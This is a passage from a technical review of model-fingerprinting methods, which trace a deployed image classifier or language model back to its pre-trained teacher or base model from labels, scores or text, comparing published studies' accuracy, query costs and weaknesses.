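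Qiu and colleagues return a set of possible sources because a model can have several ancestors. They measure how much each candidate's answers differ from the suspect's, then test the null hypothesis that all the candidates are equally different from the suspect. For each prompt, they randomly reassign the measured differences among the candidates, and they repeat this shuffling many times (1,000 by default) on the same prompts. If the closest candidate is much closer than in the shuffled data, they add it to the set, remove it from the pool and test the rest. They stop when the test finds no significant difference among the remaining candidates in how close they are to the suspect.

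Their theorem states that, as the number of prompts grows, the list will include every true source with at least 95% probability. Its stated conditions are that the prompts are independent and that the differences vary between prompts and don't have extremely heavy tails. These conditions can't be enough. If heavy retraining made a true source just as different from the suspect as every other candidate, the null hypothesis would be true and the procedure would usually return an empty list. The guarantee therefore also depends on true sources remaining closer to the suspect than other models are, as Nikolić and colleagues' method does.

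The theorem limits how often the list omits a true source, but someone accused of copying would care more about how often it includes a wrong one. With two true sources among 50 candidates, the list contained both in 96% of tests and had 2.1 models on average, so it included few wrong ones. When there was one true source or none, larger candidate pools made the results worse, which the researchers attribute to other models that resemble the true source, such as those from the same family.

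Qiu and colleagues also propose using the p-value as a "non-infringement score", treating a high value as evidence that the suspect isn't a copy. The average p-value was above 0.85 when no candidate was a source and close to zero when at least one was. But a high p-value only means the test found no clear difference between the candidates. A heavily retrained copy could get the same score as an independent model.

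Their method could work with image pairs, because it accepts any measure of difference. The tester would use the same photos for every candidate and record, for each photo, which candidates' synthetic inputs matched. On the shop's classifier, the method would first add ResNet18 to its list, with 82 matches out of 100. It would probably then add DenseNet121, which isn't a teacher of the classifier, because its 31 matches are far enough above the other two candidates' 22 and 12 to reject the hypothesis that all three match equally often. The tester should therefore treat the list as a set of models to investigate, and use control students to decide which of them to name.

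## Students that were fine-tuned, cut short or built on near-identical teachers

The main 2022 results come from students that keep the teacher's whole feature extractor unchanged. Developers often keep fewer layers than a tester expects, retrain the layers they keep, or start from a slightly modified version of a public model. Each of these changes affects the student's labels differently, so a tester can sometimes work out which one was made and adjust the test.

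### Students that copied fewer layers

If the shop's developer had removed the last of ResNet18's five blocks before adding the new head, the tester would probably get no answer. This student's head would start after block 4, where two images matched at the end of block 5 can have quite different features. ResNet18 would therefore match little better than the wrong candidates.

Chen and colleagues consider an unknown depth rare, because the number of layers to reuse is usually public knowledge when a teacher comes out. For the remaining cases they propose a search:

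1. Make a set of pairs for every block where the copied part could end.
2. Send the pairs for the earliest block and apply the usual rule, including the threshold.
3. If the rule names a candidate, record the candidate and the depth, then move one block deeper.
4. Stop at the first "no answer" and report the last candidate and depth recorded.

Since a match at a copied block carries through to the label of a frozen student, the true teacher should match well down to the last copied block and then drop. For the shop's shortened student, the results might look like this:

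| Images matched at the end of | ResNet18 | Best other candidate | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2 | 98% | 90% | ResNet18, 2 blocks |
| Block 3 | 97% | 71% | ResNet18, 3 blocks |
| Block 4 | 95% | 38% | ResNet18, 4 blocks |
| Block 5 | 22% | 18% | No answer, so stop |

Chen and colleagues tried the search on 126 frozen students built without the teacher's last block and 126 built without the last two. It identified the teacher of all 126 students in the first group but only 83 (65.9%) in the second. They attribute the drop to the early layers, which are generic and so do little to distinguish one teacher from another.

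The pairs themselves also get worse at earlier blocks. With pairs from the third-last block, Chen and colleagues identified only 71% of the teachers of CIFAR10 students that had copied everything. That is close to the 66% for students without the last two blocks, where the third-last block is the deepest available. A tester who has to use that block can expect to fail around a third of the time. That rate is an average over students missing very different shares of their teachers, since two blocks are two-fifths of ResNet18's total but only a ninth of MobileNetV2's. Chen and colleagues don't break the 83 successes down by teacher.

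The stopping rule can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one if a wrong candidate passes the threshold one block beyond the true depth. This is a particular risk with two-class students, because wrong candidates often match them well. It is safer to keep the proportions for every depth and look for a candidate that matches well and then drops sharply.

### How much retraining a pair can survive

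Fine-tuning replaces the teacher's feature extractor F with a modified version, F′. Suppose it moves the feature vector of each image in a pair by at most δ, and the two vectors were a distance e apart on the original teacher. Their distance in the student is then limited by

$$\lVert F'(x') - F'(x) \rVert_2 \le e + 2\delta$$

For a one-layer head, the labels must agree if this distance is below the safe limit described earlier, m / ‖v_a − v_b‖₂. With a safe limit of 2 and an initial distance of 0.4, they must agree for any δ below 0.8. They may also agree for larger δ, because two vectors that move in the same direction stay close together.

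This formula doesn't include the number of retrained layers. δ can stay small when every layer changes very slightly, and it can be large when just one layer changes a lot.

Chen and colleagues tested students with the last one, two, three, four or five blocks retrained. They plot the success rates without giving the numbers, and describe a general decline as more of the network is retrained. The true teacher's matching proportion falls towards those of the other candidates, so eccentricity drops even while the true teacher still has the highest proportion.

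The curves reflect both the number of retrained blocks and the learning rate. Chen and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 for up to three blocks, but cut it to 0.00001 for four or five to keep training stable. With the Adam optimiser, 1,000 steps in the same direction would change a weight by about 1 at the higher rate and 0.01 at the lower one. Some curves change direction at three blocks, and the researchers suggest that the smaller weight changes may have made students with four or five retrained blocks easier to identify. That explanation supports the view that the size of the weight changes matters more than the number of retrained layers, but a direct test would vary the learning rate while retraining the same blocks.

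The higher rate may also have produced at least one student that nobody could test. The three MNIST students built on PyTorchCV's AlexNet with three retrained blocks averaged 69.57% accuracy, compared with 99.53% for two blocks and 99.40% for four. The three would have that average if two scored about 99.5% and the other gave every digit the same label.

Gentle retraining of many layers can also be the developer's best option. The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR10:

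| Teacher | Batch normalisation | Frozen | Last block retrained (rate 0.001) | Last five blocks retrained (rate 0.00001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (PyTorch) | No | 62.35% | 87.35% | 89.77% |
| AlexNet (PyTorchCV) | No | 71.39% | 88.20% | 90.51% |
| VGG16 | No | 71.57% | 87.24% | 93.51% |
| VGG19 | No | 67.50% | 87.13% | 93.48% |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 88.02% | 89.55% | 94.67% |
| DenseNet121 | Yes | 91.80% | 87.79% | 94.70% |
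| MobileNetV2 | Yes | 89.87% | 84.16% | 89.99% |

For all seven teachers on CIFAR100, however, retraining five blocks at the low rate gave worse results than retraining one block at the high rate. So a tester can't assume that a well-built student has changed only slightly.

### Batch normalisation

Fine-tuning reduced eccentricity most for students of ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, and had less effect on students of the AlexNets and VGGs. Chen and colleagues suspect batch normalisation, which only the first three networks use. A batch-normalisation layer subtracts a mean μ from each value and divides by a standard deviation. During training it calculates these from the current batch of images, and it also keeps running averages for use once the model is in service. With PyTorch's default setting, each step updates the mean as follows:

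$$\mu_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,\mu_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

After 50 steps, the teacher's original mean contributes about 0.5% of the stored value. The learning rate has no direct effect on this update, so a developer who retrains the weights at a very low learning rate can still almost completely replace the teacher's averages.

The earlier three-pixel example shows how this can break a pair. Candidate A adds the first two pixels, so the photo (3, 1, 2) and the synthetic input (1, 3, 2) both give a total of 4. If new averages made the network multiply the first pixel by 1.5 before the addition, the totals would become 5.5 and 4.5. The pair would no longer match, even though the addition hadn't changed. If the network multiplied both pixels by 1.5, the pair would still match, because both totals would be 6.

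The experiment doesn't prove that batch normalisation is responsible, because ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121 also have connections that skip some of their layers, which the AlexNets and VGGs lack. PyTorch publishes versions of VGG16 with and without batch normalisation, so a researcher could separate the two explanations by fine-tuning both.

Batch normalisation can also alter a student that its developer believes is frozen. In PyTorch, marking the weights as untrainable doesn't stop the batch normalisation layers from updating their running averages. The developer also has to put those layers into evaluation mode.

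### Treating retrained layers as part of the head

If the developer retrained only the last block, the earlier ones may still be exact copies of the teacher's. A pair that matches at the last unchanged block will get the same label however much the later layers changed. The tester can therefore treat the retrained block as part of the head and use the same search over depths. Chen and colleagues suggest using shallower pairs against developers who retrain to hide the teacher, and the same reasoning applies to ordinary fine-tuning.

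As a rough guide, the results for shortened students suggest that the approach will work well when the developer retrained one block and less well when they retrained two. It requires the earlier blocks to be unchanged, including any batch-normalisation averages. If the developer retrained every layer, no layer is an exact copy of the teacher's, and the tester has to rely on the changes being small.

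### Two versions of one teacher

A modified copy of a teacher causes a different problem, because the pairs match too widely. To test this, Chen and colleagues made backdoored versions of ResNet18 and the two AlexNets by fine-tuning the clean models. They used half of a dataset's classes to prepare each teacher and the other half to train its students. This gave them 27 students of backdoored teachers and 27 of clean ones. (The main text and the appendix disagree about whether one of the three datasets was CIFAR100 or STL10.)

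The six candidate teachers for each dataset were a clean and a backdoored version of each of the three networks. The method identified the correct teacher for 19 of the 27 students of backdoored teachers and 15 of the 27 students of clean teachers.

Both results are much better than a blind guess among six, which would be right about four or five times in 27. But a tester who always recognised the underlying network and tossed a coin to choose the version would average 13.5. If the students are treated as independent, which overstates the evidence, that tester would get at least 19 right about 3% of the time and at least 15 right about 35% of the time. The clean result is therefore consistent with the method being unable to tell the versions apart.

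A "backdoored" verdict is correspondingly weak evidence. If the method's only errors were confusing the two versions of the right network, it would give that verdict for 70% of the students of backdoored teachers and 44% of the students of clean teachers. An investigator who started with a 10% suspicion that the teacher was backdoored should then raise it to only about 15%.

A tester can recognise this problem when two candidates from the same family match well and score almost equally. Both will pass the threshold, but the eccentricity will be low. The tester can then reasonably conclude only that the student came from ResNet18 or a close derivative. *Stemma* addresses only this broader question, for language models.

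Nanda and colleagues' objective might produce pairs that separate the versions better, but it can't help with a modified version the tester doesn't have.

Fu and colleagues distinguished two closely related encoders (their term for feature extractors) in a different setting. LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that answers questions about images, uses CLIP ViT-L/14-336px, which OpenAI made by training CLIP ViT-L/14 further at a higher resolution. The researchers had LLaVA rate the similarity of paired images from 0 to 1. The ratings averaged 0.73 for the correct encoder's pairs and 0.61 for ViT-L/14's. These ratings carry more information than a single class label, so the result doesn't show that labels would have been enough.

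### Frozen encoders today

The method is best suited to students whose developers trained only a new head, including those built on modern encoders. A student with a one-layer head of this kind is often called a linear probe. Fu and colleagues identified the encoder in 16 of their 18 services, including all three built on CLIP ViT-L/14, and got no answer for the remaining two services.

But some of these identifications rest on very few matches. The correct encoder's matching proportion ranged from 2% to 58%, and in seven of the 18 services it was below the 0.3 threshold from 2022. On Food-101, a dataset of 101 kinds of food, CLIP matched on one of its 50 pairs and the other five candidates matched on none. Under Fu and colleagues' relative rule, that single match was enough to identify CLIP, with a z-score of 2.04.

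When the researchers removed the correct encoder from the candidates for the six CIFAR-10 services, the rule named a wrong encoder in one case, again because of a single matching pair. A tester using this rule should also require a minimum number of matches.

The low proportions may be partly due to weak pairs, since Fu and colleagues didn't have the encoders' weights and made images of only 64 × 64 pixels. A tester who has downloaded the weights can make much closer matches, but no published label-only test appears to have measured how much this would help with a transformer.

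### Fine-tuned transformers

Developers still often fine-tune the whole encoder. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common for moderately sized vision encoders and for specialised subjects, while methods that train few weights are becoming more important.

Transformers usually use layer normalisation, which calculates the mean and standard deviation separately for each input and stores no running averages, so they avoid the batch-normalisation problem. Ordinary weight changes can still change the features substantially. Zu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping Representation Similarity in Finetuning for Medical Image Analysis*, used CKA to measure this change in ViT-B/16, a 12-layer vision transformer. A CKA of 1 means the features are the same apart from a rotation or a uniform change of scale.

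After full fine-tuning on five medical datasets, CKA between the original and fine-tuned features ranged from 0.32 to 0.61 and averaged 0.52. Networks trained from scratch on the same data averaged 0.45. On two of the datasets, skin lesions and colon tissue, the network trained from scratch was more similar to the pre-trained model than the fine-tuned one was.

The features didn't have to change so much for a student to reach high accuracy. When Zu and colleagues added a term to the training objective that kept the features similar, average CKA rose to 0.68 and the average performance score fell by only 0.99 points. Two students of the same teacher could therefore perform about equally well but differ greatly in how easily a tester can identify that teacher.

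A second study, *Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation* (Zu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), fully fine-tuned three transformers on images of skin lesions, 20 times each. CKA fell sharply early in training and generally ended below 0.4 for an ImageNet-trained transformer and OpenCLIP, and below 0.45 for DINOv2. Training settings may have contributed to these low values, since the learning rate was 0.0006, 60 times the lower rate in the 2022 fingerprinting experiment.

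Cheaper methods don't necessarily preserve the features either. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W in place and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 4, B and A contain 6,144 trainable numbers, about 1% of the 589,824 in W. AdaptFormer instead adds small trainable modules to the network. The table combines the CKA values from the first medical study with the available label-only evidence:

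| What the developer trained | CKA with the original features | Label-only tests of transformer students |
|---|---|---|
| New head only | 1 | Three, all correct (Fu and colleagues) |
| Last three layers | 0.844 | None found |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.847 | None found |
| AdaptFormer | 0.517 | None found |
| All layers | 0.32–0.61 | None found |

On average, AdaptFormer changed the features about as much as full fine-tuning did, despite training far fewer weights. This is further evidence that the number of trained weights or layers is a poor predictor of how much the features change.

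LoRA and retraining the last three layers give almost the same CKA, but retraining leaves the first nine layers as exact copies of the teacher's, so the tester can match images at layer nine. LoRA often changes layers throughout the network, which leaves no exact copy beyond the first few operations.

There is also no general rule about which layers change most. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares two versions of a robot-control model and reports that fine-tuning changed the final third of the layers and left the rest nearly intact. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports CKA values of about 0.7 to 0.9 for roughly the last tenth of the layers. But *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) reports 0.852 at layer 8 and only 0.457 at layer 13 of a 40-layer model fine-tuned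 to judge flood depth from photos. The task also matters. In *SliceFine* (2025), larger updates barely moved the final layer on two tasks about recognising equivalent sentences, but moved it further on tasks about sentiment and grammar.

CKA can't be converted into an expected matching proportion. Nanda and colleagues' separately trained ResNet18s scored close to 1 but disagreed on many synthetic images, so neither a LoRA student's 0.847 nor a fully retrained student's 0.32 is enough to determine whether that student's pairs will match.

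A tester who thinks the suspect is a fine-tuned transformer should include LoRA and full fine-tuning, at several learning rates, when building trial students from the candidate teacher. If even the lightly retrained students rarely match, a low proportion of matches from the suspect is almost no evidence about whether it came from that teacher.

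## Other identification methods and the access each one needs

The image-pair method suits the least informative services, which return only a single label from classes the teacher never had. If the service also returns scores, a tester can identify a frozen student's teacher with about a tenth of the queries. If the classifier kept its teacher's classes, the tester can use ordinary photos. Services that return text need different methods, which must allow for wording that varies between answers.

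### When the service returns scores

Wang and colleagues' 2018 method applies to students with a one-layer head. Such a head multiplies the feature vector by a matrix of weights W and adds a bias vector b, which contains one fixed number for each class:

$$S(x) = W F(x) + b$$

If every number in the feature vector F(x) is zero, only b remains. For each candidate, the tester searches for an image that produces an all-zero feature vector. The search works like the one for a synthetic input, except that the target is zero instead of a photo's features. An image that produces zeros on ResNet18 is unlikely to do so on VGG16.

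Wang and colleagues expected the biases to be similar for all classes, so that a zero feature vector would give every class almost the same probability. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth. For c classes with probabilities p₁ to p_c, it is:

$$G = \frac{1}{2c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} \sum_{j=1}^{c} |p_i - p_j|$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all classes are equally likely. If the shop's ten-class student gives a photo probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 for three classes and zero for the rest, the coefficient is 0.84. If it instead gives five classes 0.098 each and the other five 0.102 each, the coefficient is 0.01.

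The researchers tested seven students, each with a different teacher and only its last layer trained. They made ten images for each candidate and averaged the coefficients:

| What the students received | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Features set to zero inside the network | Below 0.011 |
| Zero-feature images made on the true teacher | 0.004–0.058 |
| Zero-feature images made on another candidate | 0.443–0.975 |
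| Ordinary test images | 0.648–0.999 |

Seventy queries per student were enough to identify the true teacher every time. The researchers suggested a cut-off of 0.1 for the coefficient. For the two releases of InceptionV3, the coefficient was below 0.075 for the correct release and above 0.751 for the wrong one.

They also built students by following the instructions for three machine-learning platforms. The student from Google's tutorial gave 0.061 for the correct version of InceptionV3 and more than 0.406 for every other candidate. The Microsoft and PyTorch students gave 0.0045 and 0.004 for their correct teachers.

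The cut-off is less reliable when a student has few classes. The highest possible coefficient is (c − 1)/c, which is 0.9 for ten classes and 0.5 for two. A two-class student that gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has a coefficient of only 0.1, so a wrong candidate could pass just because the student is uncertain about a strange image. Comparing the candidates with each other is safer than relying on the cut-off alone.

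Small distortions of the scores should do little harm, because the true and false values are so far apart. The tester may not need all the scores. If the highest score from a ten-class student is 0.102, the others must average just under 0.1, so the scores are nearly flat. But a label alone is not enough, because every zero-feature image would get the label with the largest bias, and students often give strange images the same label anyway.

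The method fails when the developer retrains the copied layers. The coefficient was above 0.839 for every candidate on both the traffic-sign student, whose later layers had changed, and the flower student, whose layers had all changed. High values for every candidate therefore mean either that the true teacher is missing from the pool or that the developer retrained the copied layers, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the scores.

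If the student's head has hidden layers, as all of Chen and colleagues' ten-class heads did, a zero feature vector still produces fixed scores, but they need not be flat. Some newer teachers may not be able to produce a zero vector at all. Many vision transformers end with layer normalisation, which gives the features a fixed spread and then adds learned offsets, so generally no input makes them all zero.

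In these cases, a tester with access to scores can use fingerprinting pairs again and compare the full lists of scores for the two images. A frozen student of the right teacher should give nearly identical lists, whatever its head looks like. Agreement to several decimal places is much less likely to be a coincidence than matching labels from a two-class student, unless the student puts nearly all the probability on one class for both images.

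### When the classes are the same

Some developers deploy a public classifier with its original classes, perhaps after compressing it or training it a little further. The tester can then send it ordinary photos and compare its labels with each candidate's.

*FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) tested this on 35 public ImageNet classifiers and 1,046 modified versions. The modifications included removing some weights (pruning), storing weights less precisely, light retraining, and compressing the input photos. Each modified version had to keep at least 85% of its original accuracy.

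If the service uses one of these 1,081 models exactly, the tester can find it by elimination. The tester first runs every model on a large collection of photos and stores the labels. The next photo to send is the one expected to leave the fewest possibilities. Suppose four models remain:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Models expected to remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo 1 | Husky | Husky | Husky | Wolf | 2.5 |
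| Photo 2 | Husky | Husky | Wolf | Wolf | 2 |
| Photo 3 | Husky | Husky | Wolf | Malamute | 1.5 |

For photo 3, the service is equally likely to answer "husky", which leaves two models, or to give another answer, which leaves one. The average is 1.5, so the tester sends photo 3, removes every model that disagrees with the service and repeats the calculation. This is a greedy algorithm because it makes the best choice at each step without planning ahead.

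In Maho and colleagues' experiments, the tester needed at most five photos to identify each model, except for a few modified versions of the same original that gave identical labels on every photo. As a rule of thumb, each model added to the pool requires 0.002 more queries on average, so another 1,000 models would add about two queries, compared with 100,000 for the image-pair method.

Elimination fails if the developer has modified the model in a way that the tester hasn't reproduced. The modified version will sometimes disagree with its own original, and a single disagreement would remove the right answer. For this case, the researchers compare the models statistically. They record whether the candidate labels each photo correctly (Y) and whether the service does (Z), then calculate a distance:

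$$D = 1 - \frac{I(Y;Z)}{\min(H(Y),\,H(Z))}$$

H is again entropy, here of each record, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one record helps to predict the other. The distance is 0 for identical records and 1 for unrelated ones. Suppose the candidate and the service are each right on 50 of 100 photos. The distance is 0.47 if they are both right on 45 and both wrong on 45, and it is 1 if they are both right on 25 and both wrong on 25.

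The photos have to be difficult, because any two good models will label easy ones correctly. With 100 random photos, the distance detected 79.4% of the modified versions of a suspected model, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of other models. With the photos on which the known models disagreed most, it detected 95.2%.

Finding the right original among 30 candidates took more queries. The success rate was 81.3% with 100 photos and 91.8% with 500. The researchers set the threshold using five other models left out of the pool, so that the test would name a wrong original for only 5% of the versions made from those five. With about 300 photos or more, the test's only failures for models in the pool were those where it gave no answer.

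This test worked less well when the service returned its five highest-ranked labels, with a success rate of 48.0% for 100 photos. The distance then depends on the correct label's position in the list, so there are more possible outcomes to estimate from the same number of photos.

Neither version works on the shop's student, because its list of classes differs from the candidates'. Elimination would remove every candidate at once, and the distance requires both models to be right or wrong on the same classification task. A tester could look for a looser relationship between the two sets of labels, but would probably find one for every good candidate.

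### How much a simple comparison can do

*Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) describes an even simpler test for unchanged classes. The tester picks photos that the original model gets wrong and checks whether the suspect makes the same mistakes. Good models agree when they are right but tend to make different mistakes. The researchers call the test the Anna Karenina Heuristic (AKH), after the novel's opening line about happy families being alike and unhappy ones differing.

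They also show how much this choice of photos helps. Suppose the original has accuracy α, an unrelated model has accuracy α′, and they give different labels to a share δ of all photos. On a photo that the original gets wrong, the chance that their labels differ is at least

$$\frac{\delta - (1 - \alpha')}{1 - \alpha}$$

If the original is 80% accurate, the other model is 85% accurate, and they differ on 25% of photos, this is 50%. A random photo would separate them only 25% of the time.

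The researchers compared the heuristic with more complex methods on two existing collections of copied and unrelated models. The table shows the share of copies or imitations detected with 100 queries, at a 5% false-positive rate. IPGuard, an earlier method, uses images altered to lie near the original model's decision boundaries.

| How the suspect relates to the original | AKH | Random photos | IPGuard |
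|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned copy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruned copy | 91% | 71% | 94% |
| Trained on the original's probabilities | 78% | 46% | 64% |
| Trained on the original's labels | 46% | 7% | 12% |

Overall, the heuristic did about as well as the best existing methods. Godinot and colleagues concluded that the test collections are too easy to show which method is better, since almost any method finds an exact or fine-tuned copy. Most methods improved little beyond 50 to 100 queries, but ZestOfLIME needs between 1,000 and 128,000.

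In the last two rows of the table, one model imitates another without copying its layers. Sharing many mistakes is therefore evidence of some connection between two models, but it doesn't show that one contains the other's layers. A high matching proportion from image pairs is more direct evidence of copied layers.

### When the classes have changed and there are no scores

For a student like the shop's, the main alternative to Chen and colleagues' method is Fu and colleagues' Pre-trained Encoder Inference attack. It too can work from class labels alone, and it doesn't need the candidate's weights if the candidate's feature vectors are available.

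Two other methods, TAFA (2021) and MetaV (2022), have "task-agnostic" in their titles. Maho and colleagues describe TAFA's purpose as extending fingerprinting from classifiers to other kinds of model, such as those that predict a number, which is different from handling a change of classes. TAFA compares the outputs of the original and the suspect on specially altered images, so the two outputs have to be comparable.

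MetaV trains a separate classifier to tell copies from unrelated models. According to Godinot and colleagues, it needs the suspect's probabilities, so it can't work with labels alone. A classifier trained on 1,000 probabilities would probably also need retraining before it could classify a student that returns only ten.

A more promising approach is to compare each model's answers with its own answers to other images. ModelDiff (2021) measures how much a model's output changes between an image and an altered version of it, then checks whether the suspect model's outputs change in a similar pattern. SAC (2022) does this for every pair of images in a set. Neither calculation requires the two models to have the same classes. The matching proportion applies the same principle in its simplest form.

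In Godinot and colleagues' tests, ModelDiff and SAC became less accurate when the number of queries rose from 100 to 400. The researchers suspect that larger query sets make all models look more alike, related or not. A tester who uses such a method should therefore try different numbers of queries on control students before choosing one.

### When the service returns text

A generated answer can carry far more information than a label. The first token from a language model with a 100,000-token vocabulary can carry up to 16.6 bits, compared with 3.3 for a ten-class label, and the answer may continue for hundreds of tokens. The actual amount is much smaller because real text is predictable. More importantly, a fine-tuned language model usually keeps its teacher's vocabulary, so the tester can compare the two models' answers directly.

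Language models are hard to identify from their answers because the same model can word an answer differently each time, and its wording also depends on hidden instructions and settings. In 2023, Foley and colleagues published an early method for tracing fine-tuned language models to their base models. LLMmap (2025) uses hand-written prompts that bring out a model's characteristic words and style. It is mainly meant to recognise which model a service is running, and it seems less suited to detecting modified copies. When other researchers tested it on versions of Llama-3-8B compressed by storing the weights at lower precision, it detected 33.3% of them and wrongly flagged 56.3% of unrelated models.

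That test comes from Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*. They bring the answer closer to a label by treating the choice of the first token as a classification with one class per token in the vocabulary. Each prompt starts with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary", followed by a string of tokens that they optimise on the base model.

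The aim is to make the base model slightly prefer one chosen token, w⁺, to another, w⁻. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores of the two tokens, the search minimises

$$-\log\sigma(z^+ - z^-) + \alpha\,|z^+ - z^-| + \beta\,\max\Big(0,\ \log\!\!\sum_{k \ne w^+, w^-}\!\! e^{z_k} - z^+\Big)$$

Here σ is a function that turns the gap between the scores into a probability, and α and β weight the second and third terms. The first term favours w⁺. The second keeps the lead of w⁺ over the other token small, because an unrelated model is less likely to share a narrow preference. The third keeps all other tokens unlikely, so that the suspect usually answers with one of the two.

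The tester repeats this for about 300 pairs of tokens and counts how many of the base model's preferences the suspect shares. The tester sets the threshold using the counts for models known to be unrelated. If the service reports token probabilities, one query per prompt is enough. If it returns only text, the tester must send each prompt about 100 times to see which token appears more often, or about 30,000 queries in total.

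Hu and colleagues tested five base models against 463 models with further training and 230 compressed ones:

| What the service returns | Further-trained copies detected | Compressed copies detected | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 90.3–96.7% | 87.5–95.7% | 0.6% |
| Text only | 86.7–96.1% | 81.2–98.4% | 1.5% |

The ranges cover the five base models. The further-trained copies that the method missed had often become much worse at general tasks. For example, the missed copies of one Mistral model scored about 20% lower than the original on standard tests. Making the prompts takes about 60 hours on one graphics card, but the tester does this only once per base model.

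*Stemma* needs far fewer queries because it uses multiple-choice questions. The wording of the answer matters little as long as a program can tell which option the suspect chose. The tester needs the source model's token scores to select the questions, but needs only text from the suspect.

The method selects 40 of 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public test of general knowledge. For each selected question, the source model must give the same answer when the options are reordered. That answer must lead the other options by a clear margin, so that small changes to the model won't alter it. It must also be a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. This last condition resembles the Anna Karenina Heuristic, since related models are more likely to share unusual mistakes.

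The tester sends each of 40 questions with its four options in four different orders, 160 queries in all, and counts how often the suspect chooses the source's answer. In one example with Qwen-2.5-7B as the source, its instruction-tuned version gave the same answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while Qwen3-1.7B, a separate model, gave the same answer to ten. When 40 random questions were used instead, the instruction-tuned version matched the source on 32 and Qwen3-1.7B on 21.

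*Stemma* detected 86 of 98 related model pairs (87.8%) at a 1% false-positive rate, wrongly flagging at most six of 672 unrelated pairs. In a second test, which added different hidden instructions and settings, it detected 93.5% of related pairs. The method requires a suspect model that can answer multiple-choice questions reliably. Its designers did not test it against a provider who deliberately changes the model's answers.

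### Conflicting results for the same method

*Stemma* also tested Hu and colleagues' method and got an AUC of 0.516, much lower than the 0.943 to 0.994 that Hu and colleagues had reported for services that return only text. The AUC is the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, so guessing would give 0.5.

The prompt format may be part of the explanation. In the *Stemma* comparison, many of the fingerprints came from base models that received plain text, while the suspects received the same prompts in a chat format. The format clearly affected Nikolić and colleagues' method, whose AUC was 0.556 in the main comparison but 0.988 when all models received plain text. *Stemma* had a lower AUC of 0.965 when all models received plain text, but it still detected more related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate.

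A format mismatch can't fully explain the poor result for Hu and colleagues' method, because its AUC was still only 0.615 when the source was an instruction-tuned model and both sides used chat formats. The two studies also used different collections of suspects, and *Stemma*'s included merged models and models trained by distillation. Since each team found its own method best, a tester should try both on models of known origin, using the service's prompt format, before trusting either set of figures.

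### Finding which language model came first

These tests can show that two models are related, but not which one came from the other. *Stemma* counts a suspect and a source as related in either case. Identifying the parent requires evidence that differs depending on which model came from the other.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, use the fact that fine-tuning raises the probabilities a model assigns to its training examples, and that the model's descendants tend to inherit this increase. For each task, they calculate how much the average log-probability of the example answers changes from one model to another.

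TRACE-Edge scores every possible pair of parent and child models by how probabilities change from one to the other, then finds the family tree with the highest total score. For example, suppose model A is a base model fine-tuned on mathematics, and model B is A fine-tuned further on law. The probabilities rise for both subjects from the base model to B, but only for law from A to B, and they fall for law from B to A. A is the more likely parent of B because a single round of fine-tuning would explain the difference between them.

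On 25 trees of seven or nine models, TRACE-Edge found the correct parent for 74% of the models when it used the actual training examples. Choosing parents at random would succeed 12.5% to 16.7% of the time. The method doesn't need any model's weights, but the service must report the probability of text that the tester supplies. The tester must also have access to every model in the tree and know all the tasks that developers might have used for fine-tuning. TRACE-Edge can't represent a merged model, which has more than one parent.

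### Text classifiers that return only a label

A spam filter or sentiment classifier may return only a label. The language-model tests above don't apply directly to such a classifier, because it doesn't generate words or report their probabilities. No published study appears to have identified the pre-trained model behind a text classifier from its labels alone.

*Label Forensics* uses this kind of access to work out what each label means, rather than to identify the teacher. It has a language model write sentences about a wide range of words, then sends the sentences to the classifier and groups them by label. It then searches each group for sentences that keep their label when reworded and together cover as much of the label's meaning as possible. On average, about 92% of the resulting sentences received the intended label. A tester could use such sentences as probing inputs that receive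 suitably varied labels.

The harder step would be to make a second sentence with nearly the same feature vector, because a search can change a pixel slightly but can change text only by replacing whole tokens. Hu and colleagues' optimised prompts show that token searches can work on language models, although the researchers aimed to influence one token choice rather than match hundreds of features. An experiment could start with frozen text encoders and new heads, the closest equivalent of the students in the 2022 image study.

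### Choosing a method

The query numbers below are those in the published tests and cover only queries to the service under investigation.

| What the service returns | Method | What it identifies | Queries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for new classes | Zero-feature images (Wang and colleagues) | The teacher of a frozen student with a one-layer head | 10 per candidate | Fails if the developer retrained the copied layers |
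| A label from new classes | Image pairs (Chen and colleagues) | The teacher, if its weights are available | 100 per candidate | Can name a wrong model when the teacher is not in the pool |
| A label from new classes | Encoder inference (Fu and colleagues) | The teacher, if its feature vectors are available | 50 per candidate, plus the original photos | Some identifications rest on a single match |
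| A label from the original classes | Elimination (Maho and colleagues) | The exact model, if the tester has a copy | Up to 5 | An unknown modification can rule out the right model |
| A label from the original classes | Mutual-information distance (Maho and colleagues) | The original behind a modified copy | 100–500 | Needs photos that good models often get wrong |
| A label from the original classes | Shared mistakes (Godinot and colleagues) | A copy or imitation of one particular model | About 100 | Can't distinguish copying from imitation |
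| Token probabilities | Optimised prompts (Hu and colleagues) | A language model derived from a particular base | About 300 | Performed poorly in another team's tests with text-only access |
| Text | Optimised prompts (Hu and colleagues) | A language model derived from a particular base | About 30,000 | Performed poorly in another team's tests |
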